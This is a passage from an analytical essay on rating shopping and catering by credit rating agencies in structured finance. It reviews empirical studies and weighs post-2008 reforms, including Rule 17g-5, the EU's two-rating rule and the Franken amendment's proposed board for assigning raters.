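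The timing and the holders of the bonds both pose problems for this account. Subordination had been falling since 1997, five years before the capital rule for commercial banks changed in 2002, although Stanton and Wallace reply that regulators had already formulated the new rule by 2000. Commercial banks also held only 8.5% of CMBS in 2007. Insurers held 50.1%, and their capital charge for bonds rated A or above was the same throughout 1997–2008. Insurers had long had a reason to prefer a AAA bond to the mortgages behind it, since the charge on mortgages was several times higher, but that doesn't explain why standards fell when they did.

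The two explanations are compatible. Capital rules can explain why buyers tolerated little protection, and competition for business can explain why no agency kept to the standards of 2000. But if the capital rules were the main cause, changing who picks the agency would not stop buyers from wanting generous ratings.

### An agency that lost its market

In most of these studies, an agency's market share and its standards may both depend on something else, such as a change in the kinds of deals on offer. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) examines a case where an agency lost business suddenly and for a different reason. In July 2011, S&P discovered that it had been inconsistent in calculating whether a property's income would cover its loan payments. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a "fusion" CMBS deal, which combines a few large loans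 with many smaller ones, and the sale collapsed. Issuers then did not hire S&P to rate any fusion deals for more than a year.

In 2012 S&P published new criteria for these deals, which some investors called lenient, and gradually won back business. Baghai and Becker compared its ratings with those of Moody's and Fitch on the same tranches, so that differences between the loans could not affect the result. After the incident, S&P's ratings averaged 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than the others'. The difference was greater for large deals and for issuers that sold many of them, and it did not appear in other kinds of CMBS.

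An average of 0.1 to 0.3 notches is small, and the study covers a single episode. S&P's ratings can also be seen only on deals whose issuers hired it. If issuers came back to S&P only when it took a favourable view, its published ratings would look more generous even if its standard had not changed. The new criteria suggest that the standard did change. In 2015 the SEC also found that S&P had loosened its requirements without telling investors, fined it, and barred it from rating this type of deal for a year.

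New agencies also have a strong reason to win business quickly. According to Baghai and Becker, Flynn and Ghent found in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* that agencies that entered structured finance after the crisis gave higher ratings than the established ones. Griffin and colleagues cite similar evidence that DBRS rated corporate bonds more optimistically before US regulators accepted it than afterwards. The selection problem is more severe for new agencies, because issuers have little reason to hire an unfamiliar agency unless it offers them something better.

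### Ordinary corporate bonds

Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the corporate bond market as Fitch grew from a small agency into a serious competitor to S&P and Moody's. They found that the two larger agencies' ratings rose and became less informative about credit risk, but found no support for shopping. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the result and argued that Fitch tended to grow in industries that differed from others in ways that also affected ratings. After accounting for these differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels.

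Competition may even improve ratings in some markets. Baghai and Becker cite research by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurance companies got better when a second agency challenged a monopoly. Baghai and Becker suggest that competition may have helped there because the ratings were used by consumers buying life insurance, or because the market went from one agency to two instead of from two to three.

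Kronlund found rating shopping in corporate bonds. He estimated how far each agency's view of a company usually differed from the other agencies' views, and found that companies were more likely to publish ratings from the agencies that viewed them favourably. The pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating and for complex bonds. Issuers often delayed the less favourable rating until after the sale. Bonds with a biased rating were more likely to be downgraded and to default, but their buyers had already demanded higher yields.

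Shopping seems to do less damage in the corporate bond market than in structured finance. Most large companies use both S&P and Moody's, which leaves them little room to shop, and investors can check a company's accounts and its other bonds themselves. Shopping matters more where a single notch determines who may buy a bond. Griffin and colleagues note that Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found some evidence of shopping near the boundary between investment grade and speculative grade.

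### After the crisis

The European Union requires structured products to have two ratings, a rule meant to make shopping harder. Karimov and colleagues compared 8,502 European tranches sold before 2008 with 2,184 sold after 2013, when the reforms were fully in force. They measured how spreads varied with the number of ratings and with whether the agencies agreed. They treated a higher spread on bonds the agencies had rated identically as a sign that investors suspected catering. The percentages below are converted from their regression coefficients.

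| Spread at sale | 1998–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more ratings, compared with one | 19% lower | no significant difference |
| Three ratings, compared with two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Identical ratings, compared with differing ones | 19% higher | no significant difference |

Karimov and colleagues conclude that investors no longer worry about catering but still suspect that an issuer with two ratings may have hidden a third. Their evidence for the first conclusion is weaker. When they matched similar bonds to check their regressions, identical ratings made no significant difference to spreads in either period alone. Identical ratings are also a poor measure of catering, since an arranger can adjust the size of a tranche until honest agencies agree.

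The rise in the premium for a third rating suggests that a two-rating rule does not remove the incentive to shop. But these price differences reflect what investors suspected, and the ratings that issuers hid remain unknown. Karimov and colleagues also say they cannot tell how much of the change came from the rules and how much from the shock of the crisis. Some bonds in their later sample still had only one rating, which they attribute partly to uneven enforcement by national authorities.

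Owlett (2016) repeated Griffin and colleagues' study using US CDOs sold after the crisis. Many more CDOs had a single rating than before, and those with two ratings had fewer downgrades than those with one. The downgrade finding reverses the earlier result and is what one would expect if issuers shop and agencies mostly keep to their standards. S&P and Moody's also disagreed less often about AAA ratings, which Owlett attributes to arrangers sounding out the agencies informally before hiring any. The work is a student thesis, and the deals had not yet been through a severe recession.

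Two SEC settlements in 2020 concerned the newer agencies. National Mortgage News, in *Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing crisis*, reported that Kroll (KBRA) paid $2 million over its ratings of CMBS and collateralized loan obligations. According to the SEC, Kroll let analysts change their assumptions about how much a building's income would fall after a default. The SEC said these changes materially affected final ratings, but Kroll had no method for deciding when to make them and did not require analysts to record their reasons. In the CDO ratings that Griffin and Tang studied, analysts similarly added to the model's result for reasons that outsiders could not reconstruct.

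Morningstar's rating agency had paid $3.5 million a few months earlier over SEC charges that it broke conflict-of-interest rules by having analysts who rated asset-backed securities help market its services. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings, and both defended the integrity of their ratings.

The SEC did not accuse either firm of giving an inflated rating to win a particular deal. The SEC is not allowed to judge ratings themselves, so its cases will rarely establish whether a rating was too generous. Around 2014, large CMBS investors complained to the SEC that riskier deals were getting higher ratings as Kroll and Morningstar took business from larger agencies. The settlements are consistent with that complaint but do not prove it.

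### How much of the crisis shopping can explain

In October 2008, S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that there was no evidence that his agency's analysts had compromised the ratings process. Griffin and Tang conceded that the direct evidence of misconduct at the time was mainly a few embarrassing emails among more than two million that the SEC had examined. Statistical evidence has since made it hard to deny that agencies rated many structured deals more generously than their own methods allowed. Researchers still disagree about how much of this generosity came from competition for issuers' business.

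Shopping in the narrow sense probably explains little of the CDO losses. Most AAA CDO tranches had ratings from both main agencies, S&P and Moody's, so an arranger could have hidden Fitch's opinion but rarely one of theirs. Catering, which also depends on the issuer's freedom to choose, explains more, because both agencies approved AAA tranches that their models did not support.

The models would have failed even without catering. Griffin and Tang's estimate implies that S&P would have given the AAA tranches an average rating of BBB if it had followed its own rules. BBB is still investment grade, and bonds that deserve it do not usually default in large numbers. Griffin and Tang also compared S&P's two desks, and by a calculation from their figures, the average difference between the desks' correlation assumptions raised the odds of a worse downgrade by only about 9%. The odds were about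 19 times higher for a CDO backed by asset-backed securities than for one backed by other assets. The surveillance desk, which had no deals to win, also underestimated how badly those pools would do.

In the home-loan market, agencies also worked from false information. Stanton and Wallace cite a Senate inquiry into the bank Washington Mutual. The inquiry reported that a 2005 review had found fraud in 58% of the loans from one of the bank's leading loan officers and 83% of those from another. An agency chosen by a neutral party and paid a fixed fee would have received the same loan files. It might have been more willing to check them, since asking questions could not lose it the deal, but none of these studies tests that.

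The ratings are easiest to blame in commercial mortgages, because the loans did not deteriorate the way home loans did and most of the senior bonds would have been safe at the subordination levels of 2000. Researchers also disagree most about the cause in this market, since capital rules and competition both pushed subordination down. No study cited here divides the crisis losses among shopping, catering, poor models and bad data. The evidence suggests that issuers' freedom to choose their raters made ratings of structured bonds worse, but that removing it would not have prevented most of the losses on bonds backed by home loans.

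## Rules that leave the choice with the issuer

After the 2008 crisis, regulators in the United States and Europe left issuers free to choose their rating agencies. They tried instead to change when agencies earn their fees, what investors and rival agencies can see, and how many ratings a structured bond must have. Some of these rules target shopping and others target catering.

### Charging for the preview

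In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached agreements with S&P, Moody's and Fitch over their ratings of residential mortgage securities. His office had found that banks could collect free previews from several agencies and hire the one with the best result. The press release, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008), describes two changes. The agencies would charge for an initial review whether or not the bank hired them. They would also disclose every deal they had reviewed, so investors could tell when a bank had sought an agency's opinion and gone elsewhere. Other clauses dealt with bad loan data, for instance by making banks hand over the results of their own checks on the loans.

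The upfront fee mainly discourages catering, as in Bolton and colleagues' model. But according to CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies*, the payments are partial, so some of the agency's fee still depends on the result. If the bank in the earlier example paid $400,000 of the $1 million fee regardless of the result, lying would be profitable only for an agency whose reputation was worth less than $3 million, instead of $5 million.

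The fee also makes shopping more expensive, but probably not by enough to stop it. On the $1 billion pool used earlier, asking three agencies instead of two lowers the expected subordination from 18.3% to 17.5%. That saves the issuer about $160,000 a year, or $800,000 over five years. According to CBS News, agencies charged $250,000 to $500,000 to rate a CDO before the crisis. A bank could pay a third agency its full fee, discard the opinion, and still expect to save money. Disclosing the reviewed deals was more promising, since investors who know that a bank consulted an agency and dropped it can guess why.

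The agreements were never really tested. They covered only mortgage securities below prime quality, a market that had already collapsed, and the agencies say they had no new deals to rate. The agreements ran for 42 months, with six months allowed for implementation, according to American Banker's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*. They had expired by early 2013, when Cuomo's successor, Eric Schneiderman, began to examine whether the agencies had complied. An unnamed official quoted by CBS News said there appeared to have been little effort to monitor compliance. In return for the agreements, Cuomo had ended his investigation of the agencies, which paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. *Talk is cheap*, by the journalist William Rhode, reported doubts at the time that the deal addressed the underlying problem, namely that agencies make their money from the ratings they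 give.

### Disclosing the opinions the issuer rejected

In October 2009 the SEC proposed a disclosure rule for all registered bonds. An issuer that used a rating to sell a bond would have had to report any preliminary rating it had received from an agency it did not end up using. The proposal counted ranges and oral indications as preliminary ratings, which partly answers Skreta and Veldkamp's objection that issuers would pass off ratings as informal advice. The rule addressed only rating shopping, and it would not have covered most CDOs, because banks usually sold them privately to large investors without registering them.

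The SEC never adopted the proposal. Nine months after the proposal came out, the Dodd-Frank Act ended an exemption that had protected agencies from liability as experts when issuers quoted their ratings in registration documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote the ratings, and SEC staff allowed sales of asset-backed bonds to go ahead without ratings in the documents. The proposal probably lapsed because requiring issuers to list rejected ratings made little sense once the documents no longer contained the accepted ones.

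The European Union took a more limited step, requiring agencies to disclose which bonds issuers have submitted to them for an initial review, whether or not they are hired, but not the agencies' assessments of those bonds. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, this disclosure is enough to end shopping. But the premium for a third rating that Karimov and colleagues found after 2013 suggests that European investors still suspected hidden ratings. Either few investors consult the disclosures or investors do not find them informative.

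### Giving rival agencies the data

The SEC's main remedy for structured finance relies on the agencies that the arranger did not hire. In its first version, from June 2008, an agency could not have rated a structured product for an arranger without disclosure of the information the arranger had supplied. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009) put most of the accompanying proposals into force but held this one back, because commenters had raised substantial questions about how it would work in practice. The SEC adopted a revised version late in 2009, as an amendment to Rule 17g-5, and agencies had to comply from June 2010. (The same rule bars an agency from rating a client that supplies 10% or more of its revenue.)

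The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) describes how the program works:

1. An agency that an arranger has hired lists the deal on a password-protected website, with the type of product, the issuer's name, the date the rating process began and the address of a website run by the arranger.
2. The arranger promises in writing to post on its website everything it gives the hired agency, both for the first rating and for later monitoring, and to post it at the same time.
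3. Any other registered agency can get free access to the data if it certifies to the SEC each year that it will use them only to determine or monitor ratings. An agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must also undertake to rate at least a tenth of them.
4. That agency can then publish its own rating of the deal, which neither the issuer nor anyone else has requested.

In principle, giving competing agencies the same data works against both shopping and catering. If an agency inflates a grade, a competitor may issue a lower one, and an agency that the arranger consulted and rejected can publish its opinion anyway.

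In practice, almost no agency has issued unsolicited ratings under the program. A Wall Street Journal report, summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute, called the program a failure after ten years. The rating firms, a trade association, the SEC and a committee of bond investors that advises the SEC all saw little evidence of unsolicited ratings. Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* (2020) reports that the SEC could not identify a single one. Intralinks sells the data rooms that arrangers use to comply, so it has no obvious reason to play down the rule. An industry group told the SEC that, according to its issuer members, very few agencies had even asked for access to the websites. Issuers pay much of the program's cost and want to be rid of it, but the investors' committee also saw little sign that agencies were using it.

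The most obvious reason is cost. Rating a commercial mortgage deal can require visits to properties that account for up to 65% of the loan balance, according to Intralinks, and nobody pays for an unsolicited rating. Investors would benefit from one, but each would rather someone else paid for it. Within a year of the program's start, the head of structured finance at one of the three large agencies said it did "not expect to assign unsolicited ratings on a frequent basis." In 2019, the head of structured finance at another said, "We have other work to do."

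An agency that issues an unsolicited rating also takes on risks without a fee to help cover them. The Dodd-Frank Act made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies, and an agency can be wrong about a bond whether or not it was paid to rate it. The risk to client relations probably matters more, since an agency that publishes a harsh grade on a bank's bond may later have to ask the same bank for work. The program does not reduce this risk, because the arranger still chooses the agency for its next deal.

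Agencies have been more willing to publish commentaries that criticize a competitor's rating without assigning one of their own. SEC staff credited these commentaries with making the market more transparent, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*. A commentary costs much less to produce than a rating, and an agency that lost a deal can use one to tell investors that its standards were higher. But the certification allows agencies to use the website data only for ratings, so in 2020 Kane asked the industry whether the SEC should allow its use for commentaries too.

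The program has had one modest success, at least according to Fitch, a large agency. Its global head of structured finance, Kevin Duignan, said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013) that the agencies now all got the same information and knew it. An arranger can therefore no longer easily win a better grade by telling one agency less than another. But the program has not loosened arrangers' control over hiring. In Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies* (2014), Morningstar's rating agency complained that shopping was "alive and well", but said that agencies had not lowered their standards so far. At about that time, large investors in commercial mortgage bonds were telling the SEC that agencies had lowered their standards, and Morningstar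 was one of the agencies they complained about.

The SEC also hoped the program would help small agencies compete. They did gain market share in some kinds of structured bond, according to the SEC's *Annual Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2017). But there were hardly any unsolicited ratings, so they must have done this by getting hired, and their growth depended on pleasing arrangers.

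The SEC has been slow to change the program. Its 2012 study of the issuer-pays conflict considered modifying the program as one of three options, according to the law firm Orrick. In 2019 the SEC made permanent an exemption for deals sold entirely abroad by foreign issuers. Foreign regulators had wanted this exemption from the start because they feared the program would disrupt their own markets. The SEC also told its staff to evaluate how well the program worked for the remaining deals. The rule was still in force in 2024, when the SEC justified it in its *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* as a way to help "the potential issuance of unsolicited ratings."

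The same document estimates that about 1,480 new deals a year fall under the rule and that the industry spends 61,899 hours and $14.1 million a year complying with it. About 83% of that money goes to monthly updates to the data for about 9,250 older deals.

### Two ratings and rotation in Europe

In 2013 the European Union changed its rules to put three duties on issuers and agencies. An issuer that wants a rating for a structured product must hire at least two agencies that work independently of each other. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider hiring one with no more than 10% of the market, and must record it if it does not. The third duty, rotation, applies to re-securitizations, which are structured bonds backed by other structured bonds, as many pre-crisis CDOs were. An agency may rate new re-securitizations of the same originator's assets for at most four years,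 and then may not rate them again for as long as its contract lasted, up to four years.

The two-rating rule is a remedy for rating shopping but, as the worked example showed, it protects less as the number of agencies grows. The duty to consider a small agency could therefore make that rule less effective by encouraging more agencies to enter the market. The duty is weak in any case, since an issuer can satisfy it with a note in its files.

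Rotation is meant to reduce catering. An agency that must give up a client after four years has less future business to protect, and it knows that a successor with no stake in its ratings will soon examine similar bonds. But it still has to win the first contract, and Bolton and colleagues' model implies that an agency with less future business also has less to lose by lying. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, because few issuers sold re-securitizations after the crisis and EU law has banned most new ones since 2019. The European Commission reviewed the 2013 rules in 2016, found it too early to judge their full effect, and did not extend rotation to other kinds of bond.

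### Data without a paying reader

We can learn little from New York's agreement and the EU's rotation rule about whether such remedies work, because the markets they covered had nearly disappeared. Rule 17g-5 is much better evidence, because it has applied for more than a decade to a market with over a thousand new deals a year. The agencies that could read the data had the skill to spot a lenient rating, but none would have earned anything by publishing a stricter one.

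At the pre-crisis CDO fees of $250,000 to $500,000, the $14.1 million a year spent on the website program would pay for 28 to 56 full ratings, covering about 2% to 4% of new deals. The comparison is rough, because fees have changed since then and the $14.1 million is mostly an estimate of staff time. Even so, a few dozen paid second opinions a year would have given the market more independent ratings than the program has produced.

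## Assigning raters through a board: the Franken amendment and the SEC study

The rules that regulators adopted after the 2008 crisis left banks free to choose who rated their structured bonds. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, to have a new board pick the agency for each new structured bond. The Congressional Record (2010) lists the proposal as amendment No. 3991 to the financial reform bill. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, became its other main advocate.

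Franken took the idea from Representative Brad Sherman, who had offered a similar amendment in the House in November 2009. In National Mortgage Professional's *Sen. Franken, Rep. Sherman and Ohio AG Codray call for credit rating*, Sherman compared the ratings market to a league in which one of the teams selects the umpire. He argued that agencies will compete by being easy on sellers as long as sellers choose the agency. Franken also doubted that taking ratings out of federal regulations would be enough. *NRSRO Nullification* (Parsont, 2012) quotes him telling the Senate that state laws, pension funds and private investors would keep relying on ratings whatever Congress did.

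### How the board would have worked

The full text of the amendment is in an appendix to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). The amendment would have required the SEC to set up a Credit Rating Agency Board within 180 days of the law's passage. The board would have been a self-regulatory organization, a private body that makes and enforces rules for an industry under the SEC's supervision. Investor representatives would have held a majority of the seats, and issuers, rating agencies and independent members would each have had at least one. Since the board needed an odd number of members, it would have had at least seven, four of them representing investors. The SEC would have chosen the first members for four-year terms and then arranged elections.

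The procedure for a new bond had five steps:

1. An agency applies to the board to become "qualified" for a category of structured bond and describes its staff and technical capacity.
2. An issuer that wants an initial rating asks the board for one. It may not ask an agency.
3. The board picks a qualified agency by a method that it has published in advance, such as a lottery or a rotation. In designing the method, it must consider each agency's capacity and record and the opinions of institutional investors. It may not use any method that takes the issuer's preference into account.
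4. The agency rates the bond and charges the issuer a reasonable fee. It may also refuse the job in writing, in which case the board picks another agency and the SEC later publishes the reasons for the refusal.
5. Once the issuer has its initial rating, it may buy further ratings from any agencies it likes.

The amendment therefore changed who chose the agency but still had the issuer pay. It required the agency to give its rating to the issuer, but did not require the issuer to publish it. An issuer that discussed a rating publicly only had to make clear whether the board had assigned the agency. A bank might have kept a poor assigned rating quiet and advertised a better one that it bought afterwards. Informed investors would have been suspicious, because the bank could not buy the second rating until it had received the first, and the SEC could have required publication by rule. The amendment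 also did not specify what would happen if a bank withdrew a deal, altered it slightly and applied again. Under a lottery, the bank might then have been assigned a different agency.

### How Congress made the rule conditional

Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the board from the final Dodd-Frank Act and replaced it with Section 939F, which gave the SEC 24 months to study the idea and report to Congress. The study had to cover the conflicts of interest in issuer-paid and subscriber-paid ratings, the feasibility of having a utility or a self-regulatory organization assign agencies, ways to measure accuracy, and other ways of paying for ratings. Carrier Management (2013), a magazine for insurance executives, described the change as watering down the measure.

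Accounts of the law disagree about what the SEC had to do after its report. The SEC was to write a rule setting up an assignment system, "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate" to serve the public or protect investors. It then had to adopt the Senate's version "unless the Commission determines that an alternative system would better serve the public interest". The law firm Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* mentions only the second condition and concludes that the SEC must act unless it finds something better. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) also treats the rule as essentially compulsory.

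The rating agency DBRS (2011) took the opposite view, telling the SEC that it first had to decide whether any assignment system was in the public interest, because otherwise Congress would have had no reason to order a study of feasibility. One could reply that "as" refers to the form of the system, not to whether there should be one. But even the sponsors came to describe the duty as conditional. Senator Wicker's office wrote in *Sens. Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform* that the SEC was to take further measures if it found them necessary to protect investors and the public. The law also set a deadline for the study but none for the rule, so the SEC could put off the decision without missing a deadline.

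The SEC asked for comments in May 2011. According to JD Supra, its staff reviewed 32 letters, six of them from registered rating agencies. The index of the SEC's *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* lists letters from Moody's, S&P, Fitch and Kroll, as well as investor groups and Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. SEC officials also met with Franken and S&P four times each. The last of these meetings was four days after the study's deadline, when the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, met Franken and Senator Charles Schumer, as Butler (2012) recorded in *Meeting with Senator Al Franken and Senator Charles Schumer*.

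### Which agencies would take part

The board could work only if enough agencies applied. DBRS counted about 302,000 outstanding ratings of asset-backed securities in 2011. It had issued 10,091 of them, Morningstar 8,322 and Kroll none, and nearly all the rest came from the three largest agencies. DBRS also noted that when the Federal Reserve lent against asset-backed securities during the crisis, it accepted ratings from only four agencies for most kinds of bond and five for commercial mortgage bonds. DBRS thought a pool of four or five was too small to assign from.

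DBRS also expected the cost to keep small agencies out. Drawing on an estimate by the American Securitization Forum, an industry group, it put the cost of running the board at $300 million to $400 million or more, apparently per year. The amendment allowed the board to recover its expenses from the agencies, which would come to $60 million to $100 million each if four or five agencies split them. The estimate looks high. DBRS supported it by noting that FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for stockbrokers, had collected $428.6 million in regulatory fees in 2010, but FINRA oversees thousands of firms and the board would have dealt with fewer than ten. More convincingly, DBRS said that the amendment provided no money to start the board, which needed expert staff before it could charge anyone.

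The SEC's staff also worried that some agencies would not apply. Parsont, then a fellow at Columbia Law School, expected the seven smaller agencies to consider giving up their SEC registration altogether if regulation kept adding costs without adding benefits. Two Japanese agencies were already no longer registered for asset-backed securities, which DBRS blamed on the regulatory burden.

But Parsont also thought the board could keep agencies in the system. If it published a credible ranking of their performance, investors might favour the agencies that did well, which would make registration worthwhile. An assignment system could also have helped a small agency directly, by assigning it deals that issuers would not have given it. The shortage has become less serious since 2011 because DBRS and KBRA have grown, though they grew by winning business from issuers.

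### Sharing out the deals

A lottery removes the reward for leniency, because an agency gets no more work by lowering its standard, but it also removes the reward for good work. The SEC asked commenters whether an agency sure of its share would spend less on each rating or accept more deals than it could handle. Skreta and Veldkamp had raised the same problem with a single regulated agency.

Much depends on the board's ability to recognize good work. Suppose the 1,480 or so structured deals a year each pay a fee of $400,000, or $592 million in all, and four agencies each get a quarter of them by lottery. An agency that spends an extra $10 million a year on better analysis earns nothing more for it. Now suppose the board rewards a good record by raising an agency's share from 25% to 30%. That is worth almost $30 million a year, so the extra spending pays if the board has a better than one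 in three chance of noticing the improvement.

Franken's text addressed this problem by requiring the board to evaluate each agency at least once a year and, in choosing its method, to consider a mechanism that would increase or decrease an agency's assignments according to past performance. Supporters could also reply that the existing market did not reward accuracy either. *Senators Franken and Wicker Urge SEC to Implement Their Amendment* (Hamilton, 2011) summarizes a letter in which the two senators argued that having issuers pay the agencies discouraged accuracy and stifled competition. The evidence on catering supports them for structured bonds before the crisis. A lottery would therefore have been a limited improvement, since it would have removed a reward for leniency without adding one for accuracy.

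DBRS also raised practical objections. Investors' mandates often require ratings from named agencies, so the board might assign an agency whose ratings the likely buyers could not use. The issuer would then have to pay for a second rating or cancel the sale. Issuers already hire two or three agencies for many structured deals, and an assigned rating could replace one of them, so this problem is less serious than it sounds. Delay is a more serious objection. If an agency took a deal and gave up after several weeks, the bank would have to hold the loans all that time and risk a rise in interest rates before it could sell the bonds.

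The staff also saw a risk that the system would change little even if most agencies joined. DBRS had similarly argued that a board assigning work according to capacity and past activity would preserve the existing concentration. The board would therefore have to choose between giving small agencies enough work to grow and giving each deal to the agency best equipped to rate it.

### The fee

The amendment let agencies set their own fees unless the board decided that fees needed rules. Fees had to be "reasonable", but the drafting was careless, as one clause required the board to define the term and another left the amount to the SEC.

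Assigning raters through a board would have ended price competition. Issuers couldn't have turned down an agency, so they would have had no way to bargain, and agencies might have overcharged. If the board had capped fees too low, agencies might have stayed away or done less work. The SEC asked whether it could use as a benchmark the fees that agencies charged when issuers chose them. That would have tied the price of an assigned rating to a market in which agencies still had a reason to please issuers, but the fee would not have depended on the grade the agency gave.

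The SEC also asked whether the board should hold back part of the fee, such as half, until the bond had paid off, and not pay it if the bond defaulted. This would barely change an agency's incentives. Suppose half of a $400,000 fee is at stake, and an agency gives an investment-grade rating to a bond with a 3% chance of default when the grade calls for 2%. The extra 1% chance of losing $200,000 costs the agency $2,000 on average, which is less than a day's work by a team of analysts would cost. The SEC was instead concerned that investors who received the withheld fees would come to expect compensation for their losses, although fees are a very small fraction of the money invested.

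The design left a gap in monitoring. If the assigned agency had to negotiate its annual monitoring fee with the issuer, the issuer would regain some influence over the agency just when a downgrade became possible.

### Measuring accuracy

The board could reward good work only if it could identify it, so the scheme depended on measuring accuracy. Each year, the board had to evaluate the performance of the bonds an agency had rated, the accuracy of its ratings compared with those of its competitors, and the effectiveness of its methods. The SEC asked how this could work when defaults are rare, agencies use different scales, and a good economy makes every agency look competent. It also suggested that the length of the measuring period could distort ratings. An agency judged over many years might rate too low to avoid later downgrades, and one judged over a short period might rate too high.

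A standard calculation shows how much evidence the board would need. Suppose two agencies give the same grade, but 2% of one agency's bonds and 3% of the other's default within five years. We want a test that wrongly reports a difference between equally good agencies only 5% of the time and detects this real difference 80% of the time. If defaults are independent, the number of bonds needed from each agency is

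*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.03, this gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 bonds each.

If four agencies shared 1,480 deals a year equally, and every deal contained one bond of the grade in question, each agency would rate 370 such bonds a year. The table shows how long the board would need to collect enough bonds, not counting the five-year wait to see how the last of them turned out.

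| Five-year default rates of the two agencies | Bonds needed from each | Years to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 6% | 370 | 1 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 10 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 64 |

The last row is closer to what one would hope for from AAA bonds, which make up most of a typical deal. If one agency's AAA bonds defaulted twice as often as another's, the board probably could not prove it within a working lifetime. It could identify an agency whose bonds defaulted three times as often as a competitor's, but only about six years after the first bad ratings.

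Defaults are also not independent. Bonds backed by similar loans made in the same year tend to fail together, so each adds less information than an independent one would. If deals came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 between the defaults in each group, the board would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many bonds, or about 7,300 from each agency, which would take nearly 20 years at 370 a year. Differences between types of bond are a bigger problem. The CDOs Griffin and Tang studied performed very differently depending on what backed them, and an agency that happened to rate many of the kinds that did badly would look incompetent even if it had been careful.

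A lottery would solve the last problem by giving each agency a similar mix of deals. It would also allow a much faster test of leniency, because agencies rating randomly chosen pools should demand about the same subordination on average. If the figures for individual deals had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, because pools differ and estimates contain errors, the board would need only about 390 deals from each agency to detect a difference of 1 point, roughly a year's work. But the test measures how lenient an agency is compared with the others, not whether it is right, so an agency that correctly saw that a type of loan had become safer would look lax.

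A board that used such a test to share out business would also encourage agencies to stay close to the average. DBRS warned that agencies would move towards the methods the board favoured, and that the market would lose diversity of opinion. It added that federal law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings, and that a board with power over an agency's income might in effect regulate it instead.

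Parsont accepted the measurement problem but did not think it made the board useless. He recommended keeping the board's evaluations of agencies and dropping its power to assign deals, at least for now, because the market had no accepted definition of accuracy. Fund managers who wanted to rely on highly ranked agencies would have to certify that they agreed with the evaluator's methods. Those who preferred poorly ranked agencies would have to explain publicly why they disagreed. A mistake by the evaluator would do less harm under this plan, since investors could reject a bad ranking. But issuers would still choose their agencies, so an agency could still win business by being lenient as long as investors didn't care about the ranking.

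### Supervising the board and the official stamp

Moving the choice to a board creates new conflicts of interest, and DBRS listed several. An agency might rate US government debt leniently to please a board that the government had set up. It might also favour the investors on the board, who could buy its other services. A representative of the rating industry would vote on whether competitors were qualified, and investor members might choose raters for bonds that they already owned or planned to buy. The board would depend on fees from the agencies to which it gave work.

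The first of these was a current concern when DBRS wrote. S&P had removed the United States' AAA rating a month earlier, in August 2011, and DBRS cited the reaction of Congress and the Obama administration as evidence that the government was willing to put pressure on agencies. The lawyer Steven Lofchie raised a similar worry when the study appeared, in *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*. He accepted the logic of an impartial process but imagined politicians asking why particular issuers had been upgraded or downgraded.

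The amendment dealt with some of this. It banned loans and gifts from agencies, issuers and investors to the board's members and employees, and required any of them negotiating a job with one of those firms to disclose it and withdraw from decisions about the firm. The SEC could regulate the board and had to advise Congress after five years on whether to keep it. DBRS replied that the provisions did not cover the conflicts it had listed, and that recusing members each time would paralyse the board. The investor majority is the amendment's main protection, but it assumes that investors want accurate ratings, and an insurer whose capital charge depends on the grade might not.

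The second objection was that assigned ratings would appear to have government approval. Congress had told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings, but a government-sponsored board would decide which rating agencies were qualified, judge their accuracy and choose them for particular bonds. Investors might then do less analysis of their own, as the SEC noted when it asked about moral hazard. A mistake by the board would affect the whole structured bond market at once.

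Investors might have taken an assigned rating as a government endorsement, so Franken's amendment required each one to carry a written disclaimer that the US government had not evaluated, approved or certified it. DBRS thought the disclaimer would confuse people more than it warned them. The existing system already had the same problem to some extent, since the SEC registers agencies as "nationally recognized" and has to explain that this is not a seal of approval. Investors had trusted AAA ratings on mortgage securities without any board's involvement. Nobody has measured how much more they would trust an assigned rating, and the answer probably depends on whether the board published its evaluations of agencies. The amendment required it to give them only to Congress.

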